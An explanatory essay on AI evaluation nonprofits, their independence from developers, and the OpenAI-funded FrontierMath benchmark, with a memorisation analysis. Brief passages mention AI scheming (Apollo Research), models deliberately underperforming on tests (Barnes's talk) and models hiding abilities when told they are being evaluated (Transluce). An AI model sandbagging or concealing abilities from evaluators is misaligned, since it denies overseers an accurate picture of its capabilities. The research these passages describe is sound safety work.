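# Whether AI research nonprofits should separate themselves from AI developers, policy think tanks and startup incubators

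## What the three boundaries are and what they are meant to protect

A small group of organisations measures artificial intelligence but does not aim to build it. They count the computing power used to train AI models, write benchmarks (fixed sets of tasks that score and compare models), test new models for dangerous abilities and forecast where the technology is heading. Governments, journalists, investors and AI companies use the results. A measurement organisation is one whose main product is evidence about AI, whatever its legal form.

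Many of the people who do this work have ties to the companies they measure, and some organisations have drawn boundaries, which are standing rules against a kind of activity or tie. Epoch AI, a research nonprofit, set out three in *What is Epoch?* (2025), where its director, Jaime Sevilla, said that it is not an AI development company, an AI policy think tank or a company incubator.

### Epoch AI's work and its three refusals

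Epoch AI grew out of a group of volunteers who began collecting data on AI models in 2021, according to its *Making sense of AI*. Sevilla argues that, by default, a few people close to the technology will hold most of the facts about it, while policymakers, journalists and outside researchers get a partial and late view. So Epoch AI keeps public databases of AI models, the hardware that trains them and the data centres that house the hardware. It also evaluates publicly available models itself and collects the results alongside other people's scores in its Benchmarking Hub, the most visited page on its site in 2025 according to its *Epoch Impact Report 2025*. It writes benchmarks too, of which the best known is FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems that OpenAI commissioned.

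Epoch AI also sells research and advice. ARIA, a British research-funding agency, paid it for work on computing trends and received a short private report, and Epoch AI released the underlying data publicly. Sevilla wrote that the organisation tries to charge at least as much as industry consultants and that the profits mainly subsidise its free public work.

The refusals come in the same 2025 statement, and they differ a good deal in strength.

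A developer is a company that trains advanced AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, and most developers earn money by selling access to them. Sevilla conceded that many Epoch AI projects may help advance the technology, but wrote that "our goal is not to contribute to AI progress per se". The staff disagree about whether faster progress would be good, and the organisation takes no side. It will accept a project that speeds AI up or slows it down, as long as the primary purpose is public understanding. This boundary therefore depends on the organisation's motive for each project, which outsiders can't easily check.

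A policy think tank studies public questions to tell governments what to do about them. Epoch AI drew a firmer line here, saying "we won't outright make official policy recommendations". Its researchers may still analyse what a policy would do, and staff may give personal opinions. Sevilla's example of such analysis is a law that applies to any developer whose models use more than a set amount of computing power. Epoch AI might estimate how many developers the law would cover, and point out that the threshold has to rise over time for the law to stay narrow. Anyone can check whether Epoch AI follows this rule by reading what it publishes.

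An incubator gives new companies money, office space, advice or introductions, often in return for a share of ownership. "Incubating these initiatives is not the purpose of Epoch AI," Sevilla wrote, but he treated it as natural that staff sometimes leave to start new organisations. Two of Epoch AI's co-founders had done so by then, one to start Apollo Research, which tests AI models, and the other to start Mechanize, which makes data for automating work. Epoch AI may negotiate a price with departing staff who want to make money from work they did there. This is the loosest of the three boundaries, because it describes what the organisation is for and forbids very little.

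Epoch AI's refusals on development and policy still stand. Its *Our funding* page, which has entries up to October 2026, repeats that Epoch is neutral on AI progress and tightens the policy rule to exclude all advocacy, lobbying and recommendations. (Advocacy is publicly recommending a policy. Lobbying is the narrower legal category of trying to influence specific legislation.) The page doesn't give a similar answer about incubating companies.

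### Other organisations in the field

Sevilla compared Epoch AI with Our World in Data, the AI Index and Artificial Analysis, and thought none was a close match. Those three mostly compile or compare information. Other organizations in the field run or promote third-party evaluations, which are tests of an AI company or its models by people outside the company.

- Our World in Data, which a British charity runs with researchers at the University of Oxford, publishes data on long-run world trends, AI among them.
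- The AI Index, at Stanford University, publishes a yearly compilation of data on AI.
- Artificial Analysis is a company that benchmarks and compares AI models.
- METR is a nonprofit that studies whether developers are on track to lose control of their most advanced AI agents, meaning models that carry out tasks on a computer by themselves. Donations pay for nearly all of its work, and METR reports one small contract with the European AI Office.
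- Apollo Research looks for scheming, in which a model covertly works against its developer's intentions. It used to operate under a fiscal sponsor, an established charity that lends a project its legal status. In January Apollo Research (2026) announced its move to a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a public purpose written into its charter. It now has investors and a team building products to monitor AI agents.
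- Transluce is a nonprofit research lab in San Francisco. It evaluates models, investigates incidents and makes a tool called Docent for analysing how AI agents behave.
- AVERI, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, is a nonprofit that wants outside audits of leading developers to become effective and universal. Brundage, in *The Launch of AVERI*, calls it a think tank and says it does not aim to be the auditor itself, though it plans some pilot audits.
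- The AI Evaluator Forum is a network of outside evaluators that writes shared standards for their work. Transluce founded and chairs it, according to Transluce's *Governance*, and AVERI is a founding member.

### Why measurement leads towards building, advising and founding

Epoch AI needs its three boundaries because its ordinary work leads towards the activities they rule out. Developers will pay for the skill of writing tests that the best models fail, since the failures suggest what to train next. Research into how models improve with more computing power is as useful to a developer planning its next model as it is to a forecaster.

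Policy work is equally close to measurement. Officials are an important audience for measurement and sometimes a client, and after reading a forecast they will want to know what to do about it. The same small staff at AVERI builds tools for auditors and plans to propose policies, such as legal protection for auditors whose findings are unwelcome to a company.

Early knowledge of where AI is heading is worth money, and a researcher whose forecasts investors will buy may well consider starting a business based on them. Epoch AI's clients include two investment firms, Bridgewater Associates and Sequoia Capital Global Equities. Research tools can also become products, as Apollo Research is trying to achieve with its monitoring work, arguing that a nonprofit would struggle to meet the demand at scale.

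Some of the same people and donors are involved with several of these organisations. Miles Brundage, who runs AVERI, used to lead policy research at OpenAI. *Miles Brundage*, a profile published by the Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, lists him as a fellow there and as an adviser to Epoch AI and to the RAND Corporation, a much larger policy research body. His career therefore links a developer, several policy organisations and a nonprofit that refuses to be either. Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder, gives to both Epoch AI and AVERI. Schmidt Sciences and the Survival and Flourishing Fund have supported both Epoch AI and METR. A group that runs a database will know that a donor who cares how AI turns out might reasonably fund the database one year and a campaign the next.

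### Credibility, influence and access

Each boundary is meant to remove a reason to distrust a nonprofit's research. A nonprofit that built AI models would want its own models to score well. One that campaigned for a law could pick the numbers that supported the campaign, and one that launched companies could save its best findings for them. Any of these conflicts of interest would hurt the nonprofit's credibility, meaning outsiders' readiness to believe a finding because of who produced it.

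*Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) quotes METR's practical test for conflicts of interest. Staff are to write down every potential conflict, imagine publishing the list, and ask whether a sensible outsider who read it would put "materially less trust" in METR's findings. On this view, a conflict of interest is a tie that could lead a researcher to favour a party, or that gives other people fair reason to think so, even if the researcher is honest.

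Besides credibility, a measurement organisation wants influence, the effect of its work on what governments, companies and the public decide. It also often needs access, which is permission to see or use what a developer does not publish, such as unreleased models and internal records. Without access, there are limits to what anyone can find out. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, 2026) argues that outsiders have no reliable way to judge whether the leading developers' safety claims are accurate. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives two reasons for developers to withhold information: some of it could help malicious actors, and some is commercially sensitive.

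These goods conflict. Suppose a developer offers a measurement organisation access to a model two weeks before release, on condition that it tells nobody what it finds. If the organisation accepts and discovers a serious flaw, the developer may fix it, but the public learns nothing. When the organisation later publishes a favourable score for the released model, readers can fairly wonder what it has agreed to leave out. If the organisation declines, it can publish whatever it finds, but it won't see the model until after the developer has decided to release it. In 2025, Sevilla wrote that Epoch AI was considering pre-release tests for developers, which would build its expertise, but feared that non-disclosure agreements would stop it from sharing what it learned.

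Actual terms can be milder than total silence. In November 2026 OpenAI agreed to let a six-person Apollo Research team work inside the company for four months. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces Apollo's account of the conditions. Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information before publication, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may not report what employees say in conversation unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently, but it may tell readers when OpenAI declines to attest. Readers will therefore know roughly where the reports have gaps.

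Even when the terms of access are good, an evaluator who hopes a developer will invite it back has a reason to be lenient, whether or not the developer pays it. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, argues that the AI Evaluator Forum's standard for independent evaluation cannot address this pressure.

An organisation needs some credibility to have any influence, because a number that nobody believes won't change many decisions. A policy recommendation may help officials act on a finding, but it may also lead people who dislike the recommendation to discount the finding. An organisation that keeps to all three boundaries is betting that the trust it gains will outweigh the income, the staff and the direct say over policy that it gives up.

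### Four meanings of "separate"

Much of the argument about independence is confused because people use "separate" to mean different things. The word can refer to an organisation's activities, legal form, money or people, and an organisation that is separate in one of these ways may not be separate in the others.

Epoch AI's three boundaries rule out certain activities for the organisation, but they leave open who may pay it, who may work for it and what its former staff may build.

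Legal separation means that no developer owns or governs the organisation. *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter from the AI Evaluator Forum about evaluators who work inside developers with access close to an employee's, requires this. The heads of Transluce, AVERI and Artificial Analysis were among those who signed, in a personal capacity. Legal separation is the easiest kind to verify, but Bak-Coleman thinks it proves little. The Forum's twelve members are distinct organisations, but Bak-Coleman argues that the same billionaires invest in AI companies and fund the charities that support many of the evaluators, and that staff move between all of them. Bak-Coleman asks whether anyone would accept such an arrangement in oil or tobacco, and says that this criticism of structure and appearance does not depend on anyone's individual actions or intentions. It gives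 outsiders a reason to examine the evaluators' findings more closely, but does not show that any of them is wrong.

Funding divides the organisations along different lines. METR has accepted no funding from AI companies and turns down donations from employees of the leading ones, but it makes heavy use of free tokens, the units of model use that developers normally charge for. AVERI's donors include several current and former employees of leading developers, though none of the current employees are executives. Epoch AI relies mainly on donations, including $22.7 million from Coefficient Giving in October 2026, but it also lists engagements with OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI, and keeps part of its funds in AI and chip stocks. So the organisation with the most explicit list of things it refuses to do has closer financial ties to developers than METR does.

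For personal ties the order reverses, at least based on what METR has disclosed. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) quotes a report in which METR acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit. In *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, Curi (2026) reported that some White House officials and AI executives see the existing evaluation groups as too close to the top companies. Curi cited a lead outside investigator of an incident involving OpenAI whose spouse joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. METR replied that the appointment came after the investigation had ended.

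AI companies and safety officials told Curi that the research community has always been small and close-knit, and that people from the leading developers are well qualified to judge what models can do. They have a point, because much of the knowledge needed to test an advanced model comes from having worked on one. A rule against all personal ties would therefore exclude many of the people who know how to do the testing.

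## Measuring AI without building it

Epoch AI says that it is not an AI development company, but it isn't obvious where development begins. Listing models in a database is clearly not building AI, and training a model clearly is. Other kinds of work fall between the two, and they help developers more directly as they get closer to training:

1. Researchers count published models and record who trained them and with how much computing power.
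2. They test models that other people have trained.
3. They write new benchmarks.
4. They make training tasks, which a developer uses to improve a model instead of scoring it. Mechanize, the company that former Epoch AI staff founded, does this.
5. They train models themselves.

Epoch AI does the first three, sometimes for developers. Its *Funders* page lists model evaluations for xAI in 2025 and a test of Google DeepMind's AI co-mathematician on FrontierMath in 2026. One job for OpenAI, involving a verifier for a set of open mathematical problems, came close to the fourth. A verifier checks whether a proposed answer is correct. Training tasks need a verifier too, but that doesn't mean OpenAI trains on this one.

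METR tests AI models and writes tasks for testing them. In January 2026 it released a new version of its time horizon estimates, which express an AI's ability as the length of task it can complete, measured by how long the task takes humans. Testing a model can also involve training it. In the 2023 talk *Safety evaluations and standards for AI*, METR's founder, Beth Barnes, proposed giving a model extra training on a task because it might deliberately do badly on the test. Barnes reasoned that only an extremely capable model could keep its score down after that training.

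Transluce goes furthest, with a plan in *Foundation Models for Oversight* to train a large model to answer questions about another model. Suppose a researcher wants to know when a model hides its abilities during tests. A short program can give the model the same tasks with and without a notice that this is a safety evaluation, and measure the drop in quality. Transluce wants about 100,000 programs of this general kind, each with about 10,000 inputs, and would train its own model to predict their results. The training data would come to about a trillion tokens, comparable to that of general models with tens of billions of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). A researcher could then use the trained model to find tasks that might bring out the behaviour, and run the program to check.

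Transluce's *Fund Scalable Democratic Oversight of AI* describes its tools as superhuman only at helping people oversee other AI systems, so they wouldn't compete with a commercial chatbot. A research nonprofit could therefore train models and still follow a rule against competing with developers.

### Reasons not to train competitive models

A nonprofit that trained competitive models would end up evaluating its own product. Transluce's founders wrote that companies building AI "cannot be the primary arbiters of their safety" because of their commercial priorities. A charity can face a similar conflict. The nonprofit Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) trains the Olmo language models and is building Asta, a set of AI agents for scientific research. *AstaBench* (Bragg, D'Arcy and colleagues, 2025) describes a benchmark that Ai2 produced for research agents. Peter Clark, now Ai2's interim chief executive,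 co-wrote the paper.

This can distort the results even if nobody cheats. People who design a research agent have ideas about what such agents should do, and they will probably put the same ideas into a benchmark. Ai2 releases its code and evaluation tools, so outsiders can repeat the scoring, but they can't tell from that whether the tasks were a fair choice. The problem is smaller for a builder that supplies testing software and leaves the tasks to others. EleutherAI, a nonprofit research institute that trains open models, also makes the Evaluation Harness, which it calls the standard tool for measuring open models.

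Developers would also have less reason to trust a competitor with their secrets. METR has worked with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon, which all compete with one another. According to METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026), only the researchers directly involved know which developer's unreleased model they are working on, and they refer to it by a codename. A developer would have to trust a rival a great deal to rely on the same precautions.

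The closest thing to a test of this comes from Scale AI, a company that supplied training data to several developers. Fortune's *OpenAI is phasing out Scale AI work following startup's Meta deal* (2025) reported that Meta was investing $14.3 billion in Scale and had hired its chief executive, which raised concerns that Meta would see its rivals' work. Google reportedly planned to cut ties, and Microsoft and xAI were reportedly looking to pull back. OpenAI left too, soon after its finance chief had signalled that it would stay. But according to an earlier Fortune article (2025), OpenAI had reportedly decided months before to cut some of its work with Scale, so Meta's stake can't be the only reason it left.

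Scale's experience makes the worry credible, but a nonprofit training small models is a much weaker rival than Meta. In November 2026 Ai2 announced new climate models that it is developing with money from Google's charitable arm and technical help from Google Research, though Google can help with climate models without revealing an unreleased Gemini model. The more private information an organisation uses, the more it would lose by building models. METR could lose a great deal, while Epoch AI would lose less because it works mostly from public data.

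Ai2's experience suggests that training competitive models can also let competitors set the research agenda, even at an organisation with no sales targets. In an interview that Ai2 (2026) published, Clark said that being a nonprofit gives Ai2 the flexibility to work on problems with no short-term benefit. Nathan Lambert, who helped train the Olmo models, remembered more time pressure. In Interconnects' *Farewell Ai2*, he wrote that the team had been too slow to react to reasoning models. It had also wanted to release Olmo 3 by June or July 2025 and missed the date, though the delay gave it a chance to train a bigger model. In an earlier project, Tülu 3, Ai2 started from the same base model as Meta's Llama 3 and tried to beat Meta's post-training, the later stage that turns a raw text predictor into a useful assistant.

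Measurement organisations also have to keep up with new models, but they are under less pressure than developers, whose models may already be obsolete if released late. A late evaluation of a popular model is still useful.

Finally, some of the staff who would build the AI, or the donors who would pay for it, may think faster AI progress is dangerous. Epoch AI's staff disagree with each other about this, so a decision to build would put some of them in a difficult position. METR exists to warn people before humanity loses control of AI, and donors who gave for that reason might not want to fund more capable models.

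This last reason does not apply to an organisation with the opposite aim. ARC Prize, a nonprofit that makes benchmarks, says its purpose is to accelerate the development of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with broadly human abilities. It tells donors that they can influence the direction of frontier research. According to the website AI Engineer, ARC Prize's reported contributions as of August 2026 included $1 million from xAI and $2 million from Ndea, an AI lab whose founders sit on ARC Prize's board.

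### How measurement speeds up development

Measurement can help developers even when the people doing it build nothing. A hard benchmark gives developers a target. A team that is unsure whether a new method works can compare scores with and without it, and a company can advertise a high score. ARC Prize (2025) intends its benchmark to help developers, and says its purpose is to inspire progress, not to measure risk. Tests of dangerous abilities may also become targets, even if nobody wants them to. Barnes worried that people would try to raise a score even when it explicitly measured something bad.

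A benchmark's tasks can suggest tasks for training. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task, a grader scores the attempt, and training strengthens the strategies that succeeded. A benchmark problem with automatic scoring already has a task and a grader. For an article in Epoch AI's newsletter, Barber and Denain gathered views from 18 people who make or use training environments, such as a working copy of a spreadsheet program for a model to practise in. The same environment can be used for training or benchmarking, but an employee of one company that sells environments estimated that requests for training outnumbered requests for benchmarking by 10 or 20 to one.

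Most tasks cost between $200 and $2,000, and Anthropic had reportedly discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments in a year. One company, Prime Intellect, offers to pay for environments, including some based on prominent benchmarks. A researcher told Barber and Denain that the people best at this work are probably "the people who create benchmarks that actually get used".

The benchmark itself usually makes poor training material. *Environment Scaling for Agentic RL* points out that benchmarks for AI agents have a few dozen to a few hundred tasks, which is far too few for training. The tasks may also be too hard, because a model learns by comparing successful attempts with failed ones and so learns nothing from a task it always fails. Several of Barber and Denain's interviewees wanted a success rate of at least 2% or 3%. A new benchmark that no model can solve is therefore almost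 useless for training at first, though developers can still copy its design and commission thousands of easier tasks of the same kind. Published solutions may also end up in the training data of later models, as *Model evals for dangerous capabilities* warns, and that can raise scores without making the models more capable.

Research on scaling helps developers decide where to spend. A scaling law is a formula, fitted to past training runs, that predicts how much a model will improve with more computing power, data or parameters. If it predicts that extra data will help more than extra parameters, a developer with a fixed budget can spend more of it on data. Companies can also plan years ahead using research on which input, such as electricity, chips or data, will run short first. Epoch AI has done both kinds of research. Investors use such work too. In 2025, Sequoia Capital Global Equities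 was a client for research on how reinforcement learning scales.

Even Barber and Denain's article has this double use. It explains a secretive market to the public and shows anyone who wants to sell training tasks what developers want and what they pay.

### Epoch AI's rule about purpose

Epoch AI doesn't deny any of this, and its director named FrontierMath and the research on scaling as projects that may advance AI. It defends them by citing its rule that such projects are acceptable as long as their primary purpose is public understanding.

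A developer can use a benchmark in the same way whether its makers wanted to inform voters or help the developer. The forum thread *Could someone who thinks capabilities benchmarks are safety work explain...* began with this complaint. The person who started it could see why someone building an AI to do machine-learning research would want a test of that skill, but not what a legislator would do with the score.

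The best reply is that public benchmarks make little difference to developers but a lot to everyone else. One contributor to the thread suggested that developers already have all kinds of internal benchmarks, and that a public one mainly shows outsiders the progress developers can already see. Another argued that any law restricting AI above some level of ability needs a way to measure that level. Barnes similarly argued about METR's work that evaluators need not worry too much as long as they contribute only a small part of the total effort to get more out of models.

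Epoch AI took the same view when it launched in 2022. In the comments on *Announcing Epoch*, a reader pointed out that The Economist had used its work under the title "The blessings of scale", and worried about hype. Epoch AI's reply was that talking about scaling was unlikely to make major companies invest much more, because they already had huge incentives to. That argument has held up well. Barber and Denain cite a projection that OpenAI will spend about $19 billion on research computing in 2026, and one more chart is unlikely to change that figure by much.

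The reply is less convincing when a developer commissions the benchmark, as OpenAI did with FrontierMath. A company doesn't normally pay for something it could make just as well and as cheaply itself. Even where the reply is convincing, it depends on a project's effects, which Epoch AI's rule does not require anyone to consider. A project could have public understanding as its primary purpose and still help developers a great deal.

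METR's early approach dealt with effects more directly. Barnes said in 2023 that METR's default was not to publish the capabilities or techniques it discovered. It also planned a safety oversight board of people less invested in the project, who would check that the benefits outweighed the risks. Epoch AI has done something similar informally. In the 2022 comments, it recalled at least three occasions when it had dropped a project or cut information from an article, partly to avoid drawing attention to a topic.

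A group's purpose does affect who gets its results. A group that wants the public to understand AI will publish them, while a seller may earn more by keeping them secret. Two founders told Barber and Denain that developers pay four to five times as much for exclusive training tasks. Publishing also helps developers, but it doesn't give any one of them a private advantage.

The rule also depends on the assumption that people who know more about AI will make better decisions on average. A reader on the discussion forum LessWrong questioned this in response to Epoch AI's statement, because three unusually well-informed Epoch staff members had just made what the reader considered "an incredibly bad decision", apparently the move to Mechanize. A few career choices are weak evidence about how whole societies make decisions, but the comment does point to a drawback of neutrality, which is that good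 information also helps people whose aims you oppose.

### What nonprofits learn by training models

Organisations that never train models have to study finished ones, which makes some questions hard to answer. Suppose one model scores 61% on a benchmark and another scores 63%. The second may be better, or the difference may be due to chance, because a model's score fluctuates slightly during training.

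*Signal and Noise* (2025), a study from Ai2, measured how large these movements are. The researchers trained ten models of a billion parameters each, varying only the random starting values and the order of the training data, and tested every checkpoint (a copy of the model saved partway through training). They defined a benchmark's noise as the standard deviation of the scores at the last few checkpoints divided by their average, and its signal as how far apart different models score. HellaSwag, a sentence-completion benchmark, had little of either, while ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions unrelated to ARC Prize, had a lot of both. Measuring noise this way requires no extra training, but it requires checkpoints, which commercial developers rarely release.

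EleutherAI has enabled other people to do studies of this kind. It began in 2020 as an online group that wanted to reproduce OpenAI's closed model GPT-3, and its GPT-NeoX-20B was for a time the largest open-source language model. In 2023 it released its Pythia models with their checkpoints and the order of their training data, so researchers can find out when an ability appeared and what data the model had just been trained on. EleutherAI had built models mainly because almost nobody else would share any. Once other groups were releasing large models, it broadened its work from training them to studying how they learn and how to evaluate them.

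Ai2 releases the weights, training data, code and evaluation tools behind its models, according to GeekWire. Outsiders can therefore check whether a model's training data included a benchmark's questions. This is impossible for most commercial models, since Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* found the whole industry opaque about training data and compute. Lambert described Ai2's best work as research infrastructure, because it lets many other researchers study questions that Ai2 could never get through by itself.

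This work is expensive, and Ai2 has struggled to keep up. When its chief executive, Ali Farhadi, left in March 2026, the board chair, Bill Hilf, told GeekWire that it was "really hard to do extreme-scale model work inside of a nonprofit". At least ten people left for Microsoft, including Farhadi and the core of the Olmo team. Ai2's main funder had also stopped providing an overall annual budget and begun to fund individual proposals. Ai2 still has a five-year, $152 million project supported by the US National Science Foundation and Nvidia, and it was still releasing models and training software in October 2026. But Lambert thought fully open post-training methods were about as far behind as they had ever been, and falling further behind. The gap limits what Ai2 can learn about the most advanced models, because a result from a billion-parameter model may not hold for a far larger one.

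Building models also makes Ai2 a less convincing judge of other people's. Nvidia, which supports Ai2's largest project, sells chips to many of the companies whose models Ai2 might assess. Lambert made RewardBench, an early benchmark for the models that score answers during training, at Ai2 while the institute was training its own models. This doesn't show that Ai2's evaluations are biased, and its openness makes bias easier to find. But a careful reader has more to check than with a group that has no competing models.

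Epoch AI and METR can use open models such as Pythia and Olmo without training anything themselves. This gives them much of the benefit of building models for free, as long as someone else keeps funding the work. To get the same information about closed models, they need the developers' permission.

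## FrontierMath: a benchmark paid for and owned by OpenAI

FrontierMath is the clearest case of a developer's money damaging Epoch AI's credibility. The damage came from a contract that gave OpenAI the problems and most of the solutions, and from Epoch AI's delay in disclosing it. The boundary against building AI that Epoch AI published in June 2025 would not have prevented this, because writing a benchmark did not make Epoch AI a developer.

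The benchmark consists of original mathematics problems whose answers a computer can check. A typical problem takes a researcher in the relevant field several hours, and the hardest take days. Tiers 1–3, the original 300 problems, range from undergraduate to advanced graduate level. Tier 4 is a later set of 50 research-level problems.

### From the commission to the apology

The investor Nat Friedman paid for a pilot version of FrontierMath, according to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*. Epoch AI then approached several possible funders for the full benchmark. OpenAI agreed to pay, supplied technical expertise and commissioned the 300 problems.

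The mathematicians who wrote the problems signed non-disclosure agreements that only required them to keep the problems secret. Most of them apparently believed that only Epoch AI would use their work, according to a complaint described in The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*.

Epoch AI announced the benchmark in November 2024, with a paper that did not name OpenAI. The problems were new and unpublished, which was supposed to ensure that no model had been trained on them. Existing models solved fewer than 2% of them.

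Epoch AI had asked OpenAI for permission to name it before the announcement, but received permission only shortly before OpenAI presented its o3 model on December 20. OpenAI said o3 had solved just over 25% of the problems. The same day, Epoch AI added a line to its paper thanking OpenAI for its support and announced the partnership, but still did not mention that OpenAI owned the problems and could see the solutions.

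In January 2025 a contractor for Epoch AI complained on LessWrong that contributors had not known about OpenAI's involvement. Meyer (2025), in *‘Manipulative and disgraceful’: OpenAI’s critics seize on math benchmarking scandal*, reported that Epoch AI's associate director, Tamay Besiroglu, apologised and said the contract had prevented earlier disclosure. Epoch AI's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, wrote on Reddit that OpenAI had the dataset and that Epoch AI had not yet verified the 25% score. In *A Harsh Lesson About the World of Tech*, the economist Paul Romer quoted Glazer's comment and wrote of the "collapse" of FrontierMath.

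Epoch AI soon published a fuller statement that changed part of its explanation. The contract did require OpenAI's permission before Epoch AI could name it publicly, but Epoch AI now said the contract had not stopped it from telling contributors that an AI company was the sponsor. Epoch AI had told only some of them. The contract therefore explains why the public did not hear OpenAI's name for six weeks, but not why many contributors did not know that any AI company was involved. Epoch AI accepted that it should have told them.

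### What the contract gave OpenAI

The main safeguard was a held-out set, which is a group of benchmark problems whose solutions the developer being tested cannot see. These were the terms for the original 300 problems, as Epoch AI described them in January 2025:

| Matter | Terms |
|---|---|
| Ownership | OpenAI owned all the problems, including the held-out ones. |
| Problem statements | OpenAI had access to all of them. |
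| Solutions | OpenAI had access to all except those for 50 held-out problems. |
| Testing | Epoch AI could test any company's model and publish the results. |
| Sharing | Epoch AI needed OpenAI's written permission to show the problems or answers to anyone else. |
| Naming the funder | Epoch AI needed OpenAI's permission to name it publicly, but could tell contributors that an AI company was paying. |
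| Training | OpenAI promised, only verbally, not to train models on the problems. |

The right to publish was valuable because it kept OpenAI from suppressing a bad score or a competitor's good one. The promise about training was much weaker. It wasn't in writing, so outsiders couldn't read it, and they couldn't have checked whether OpenAI kept it even if it had been.

It also left other uses open. In the discussion of *Some lessons from the OpenAI FrontierMath debacle*, one participant asked whether OpenAI might have used the problems to validate a process reward model, which scores the individual steps of a piece of reasoning. A team choosing between two versions of such a model needs hard problems with reliable solutions that neither version has seen. FrontierMath would supply them, and the team could pick the better version without training on any of the problems.

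OpenAI researcher Nat McAleese said the company had not used FrontierMath data to guide the development of o1 or o3 at all. That may well be true, but the only public evidence for it is OpenAI's own statement.

The held-out set was also unfinished when Epoch AI first cited it. In the apology Meyer quotes, Besiroglu described a set that "enables us to independently verify model capabilities", but according to the fuller statement, Epoch AI was still finalising the 50 problems. So nobody could have used them to check o3's score when OpenAI announced it.

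Epoch AI tested o3 after its public release and got a lower score than OpenAI had, as TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s o3* reported in April 2025. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* lists several possible reasons for the difference. OpenAI may have given the model more computing power per problem or a better scaffold (the software that lets a model run code and make several attempts). OpenAI also used an earlier set of 180 problems, while Epoch AI used 290. Epoch AI took no part in OpenAI's test, so its own result can't confirm or refute the December figure.

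### Why people objected

Some critics suspected that OpenAI had cheated, while others mainly objected to the secrecy. Gary Marcus, a sceptic of the AI industry's claims, told Fortune that OpenAI had presented o3 in a "manipulative and disgraceful" way. He wanted OpenAI to explain its business arrangements with Epoch AI and say whether it had trained on the problems, directly or indirectly. OpenAI had not answered Fortune's question about training when the article appeared.

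The mathematician Kevin Buzzard had told the journal *Science* that mathematicians would be finished if AI could get anywhere on this dataset. OpenAI then announced its 25% score, and its funding of the benchmark became public a month later. In Ericson and Rute's *Open open benchmarks* (2025), a discussion among mathematicians who work with proof software, Buzzard wrote that he had been "tricked" into giving the quotation and called the whole affair a publicity stunt. Jason Rute, an AI researcher in the same discussion, agreed that Buzzard had reason to feel tricked, because about a quarter of the problems were at the level of undergraduate work or of the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils.

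Rute nevertheless thought people were being much too hard on Epoch AI. Mathematicians had trusted OpenAI and Google for years not to train on public benchmarks, whose answers anyone can see, so Rute saw no reason to suddenly distrust OpenAI because it had early access to this one. Rute acknowledged a conflict of interest as an AI researcher, but expected the results to more or less hold up.

This is a good argument against assuming that OpenAI cheated, but a weaker defence of the arrangement. Every developer has the same access to a public benchmark, and readers know that. OpenAI had access to FrontierMath that its competitors lacked, while readers thought that no developer had any. The contributors also lost the chance to refuse. Some might not have written problems for OpenAI at any price, and others might have charged it more than they would charge a nonprofit.

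### Checking for memorised solutions

Once the held-out set existed, Epoch AI could look for signs that OpenAI's models had memorised solutions. A model that has memorised the solutions OpenAI holds should do better on those problems than on held-out problems of the same difficulty.

Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* gives the results for GPT-5.4 Pro, an OpenAI model from the first half of 2026. By then Epoch AI was holding out the solutions to 53 of the 290 unpublished problems in Tiers 1–3. OpenAI had also commissioned Tier 4, but received only 28 of its 48 unpublished problems. The percentages that Epoch AI published correspond to these counts:

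| Problems | Solved, where OpenAI had the solution | Solved, where Epoch AI held it out | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1–3 | 123 of 237 (52%) | 22 of 53 (42%) | +10 points |
| Tier 4 | 7 of 28 (25%) | 11 of 20 (55%) | −30 points |

The result for Tiers 1–3 is in the direction you would expect from memorisation, but it could easily be chance. GPT-5.4 Pro solved half of these problems overall. If its true success rate was 50% in both groups, the difference between them would have a standard error of √(0.5 × 0.5 × (1/237 + 1/53)), or about 7.6 percentage points. Chance alone would then produce a gap of at least 10 points, in either direction, roughly a fifth of the time.

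There may still have been an advantage. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about −4 to +25 points, which is consistent with both no effect and a large one. A real gap would have to be about 21 points (2.8 standard errors) to have an 80% chance of being detected at the usual 5% significance level. A real gap of 10 points would go undetected about three times in four. OpenAI has the solutions to most of the problems, so an advantage of 10 points on those would raise the model's overall score by about 8 points, easily enough to change its place in a ranking.

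Tier 4 has too few problems for the same approximation to work well, so Fisher's exact test is more suitable. GPT-5.4 Pro solved 18 of the 48 problems. If the 48 were divided at random into groups of 28 and 20, those 18 successes would be spread at least as unevenly as they actually were about 7% of the time (p ≈ 0.07), which is just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. In any case, the difference is in the opposite direction from the one memorisation would cause.

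Earlier OpenAI models had shown the same pattern. Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* reported that GPT-5.2 Pro solved 5 of the 28 problems that OpenAI had and 10 of the 20 that were held out, and concluded that there was no evidence of over-fitting. Fisher's test gives a p-value of about 0.03 for the difference between those two rates. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reported that GPT-5 Pro solved eight problems over two runs, five of them held out.

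These three results are not independent, because they come from related models and the same problems. But they suggest that the 20 held-out problems happen to be easier for OpenAI's models. If so, the comparison is less reassuring than it looks, since the difference in difficulty could hide a modest benefit from seeing the other 28 solutions. Results from other developers' models would help settle this. If Claude and Gemini also do better on the held-out problems by a similar margin, difficulty probably explains the gap. If OpenAI's models do relatively better than Claude and Gemini on the problems that OpenAI has, that would be a reason for suspicion.

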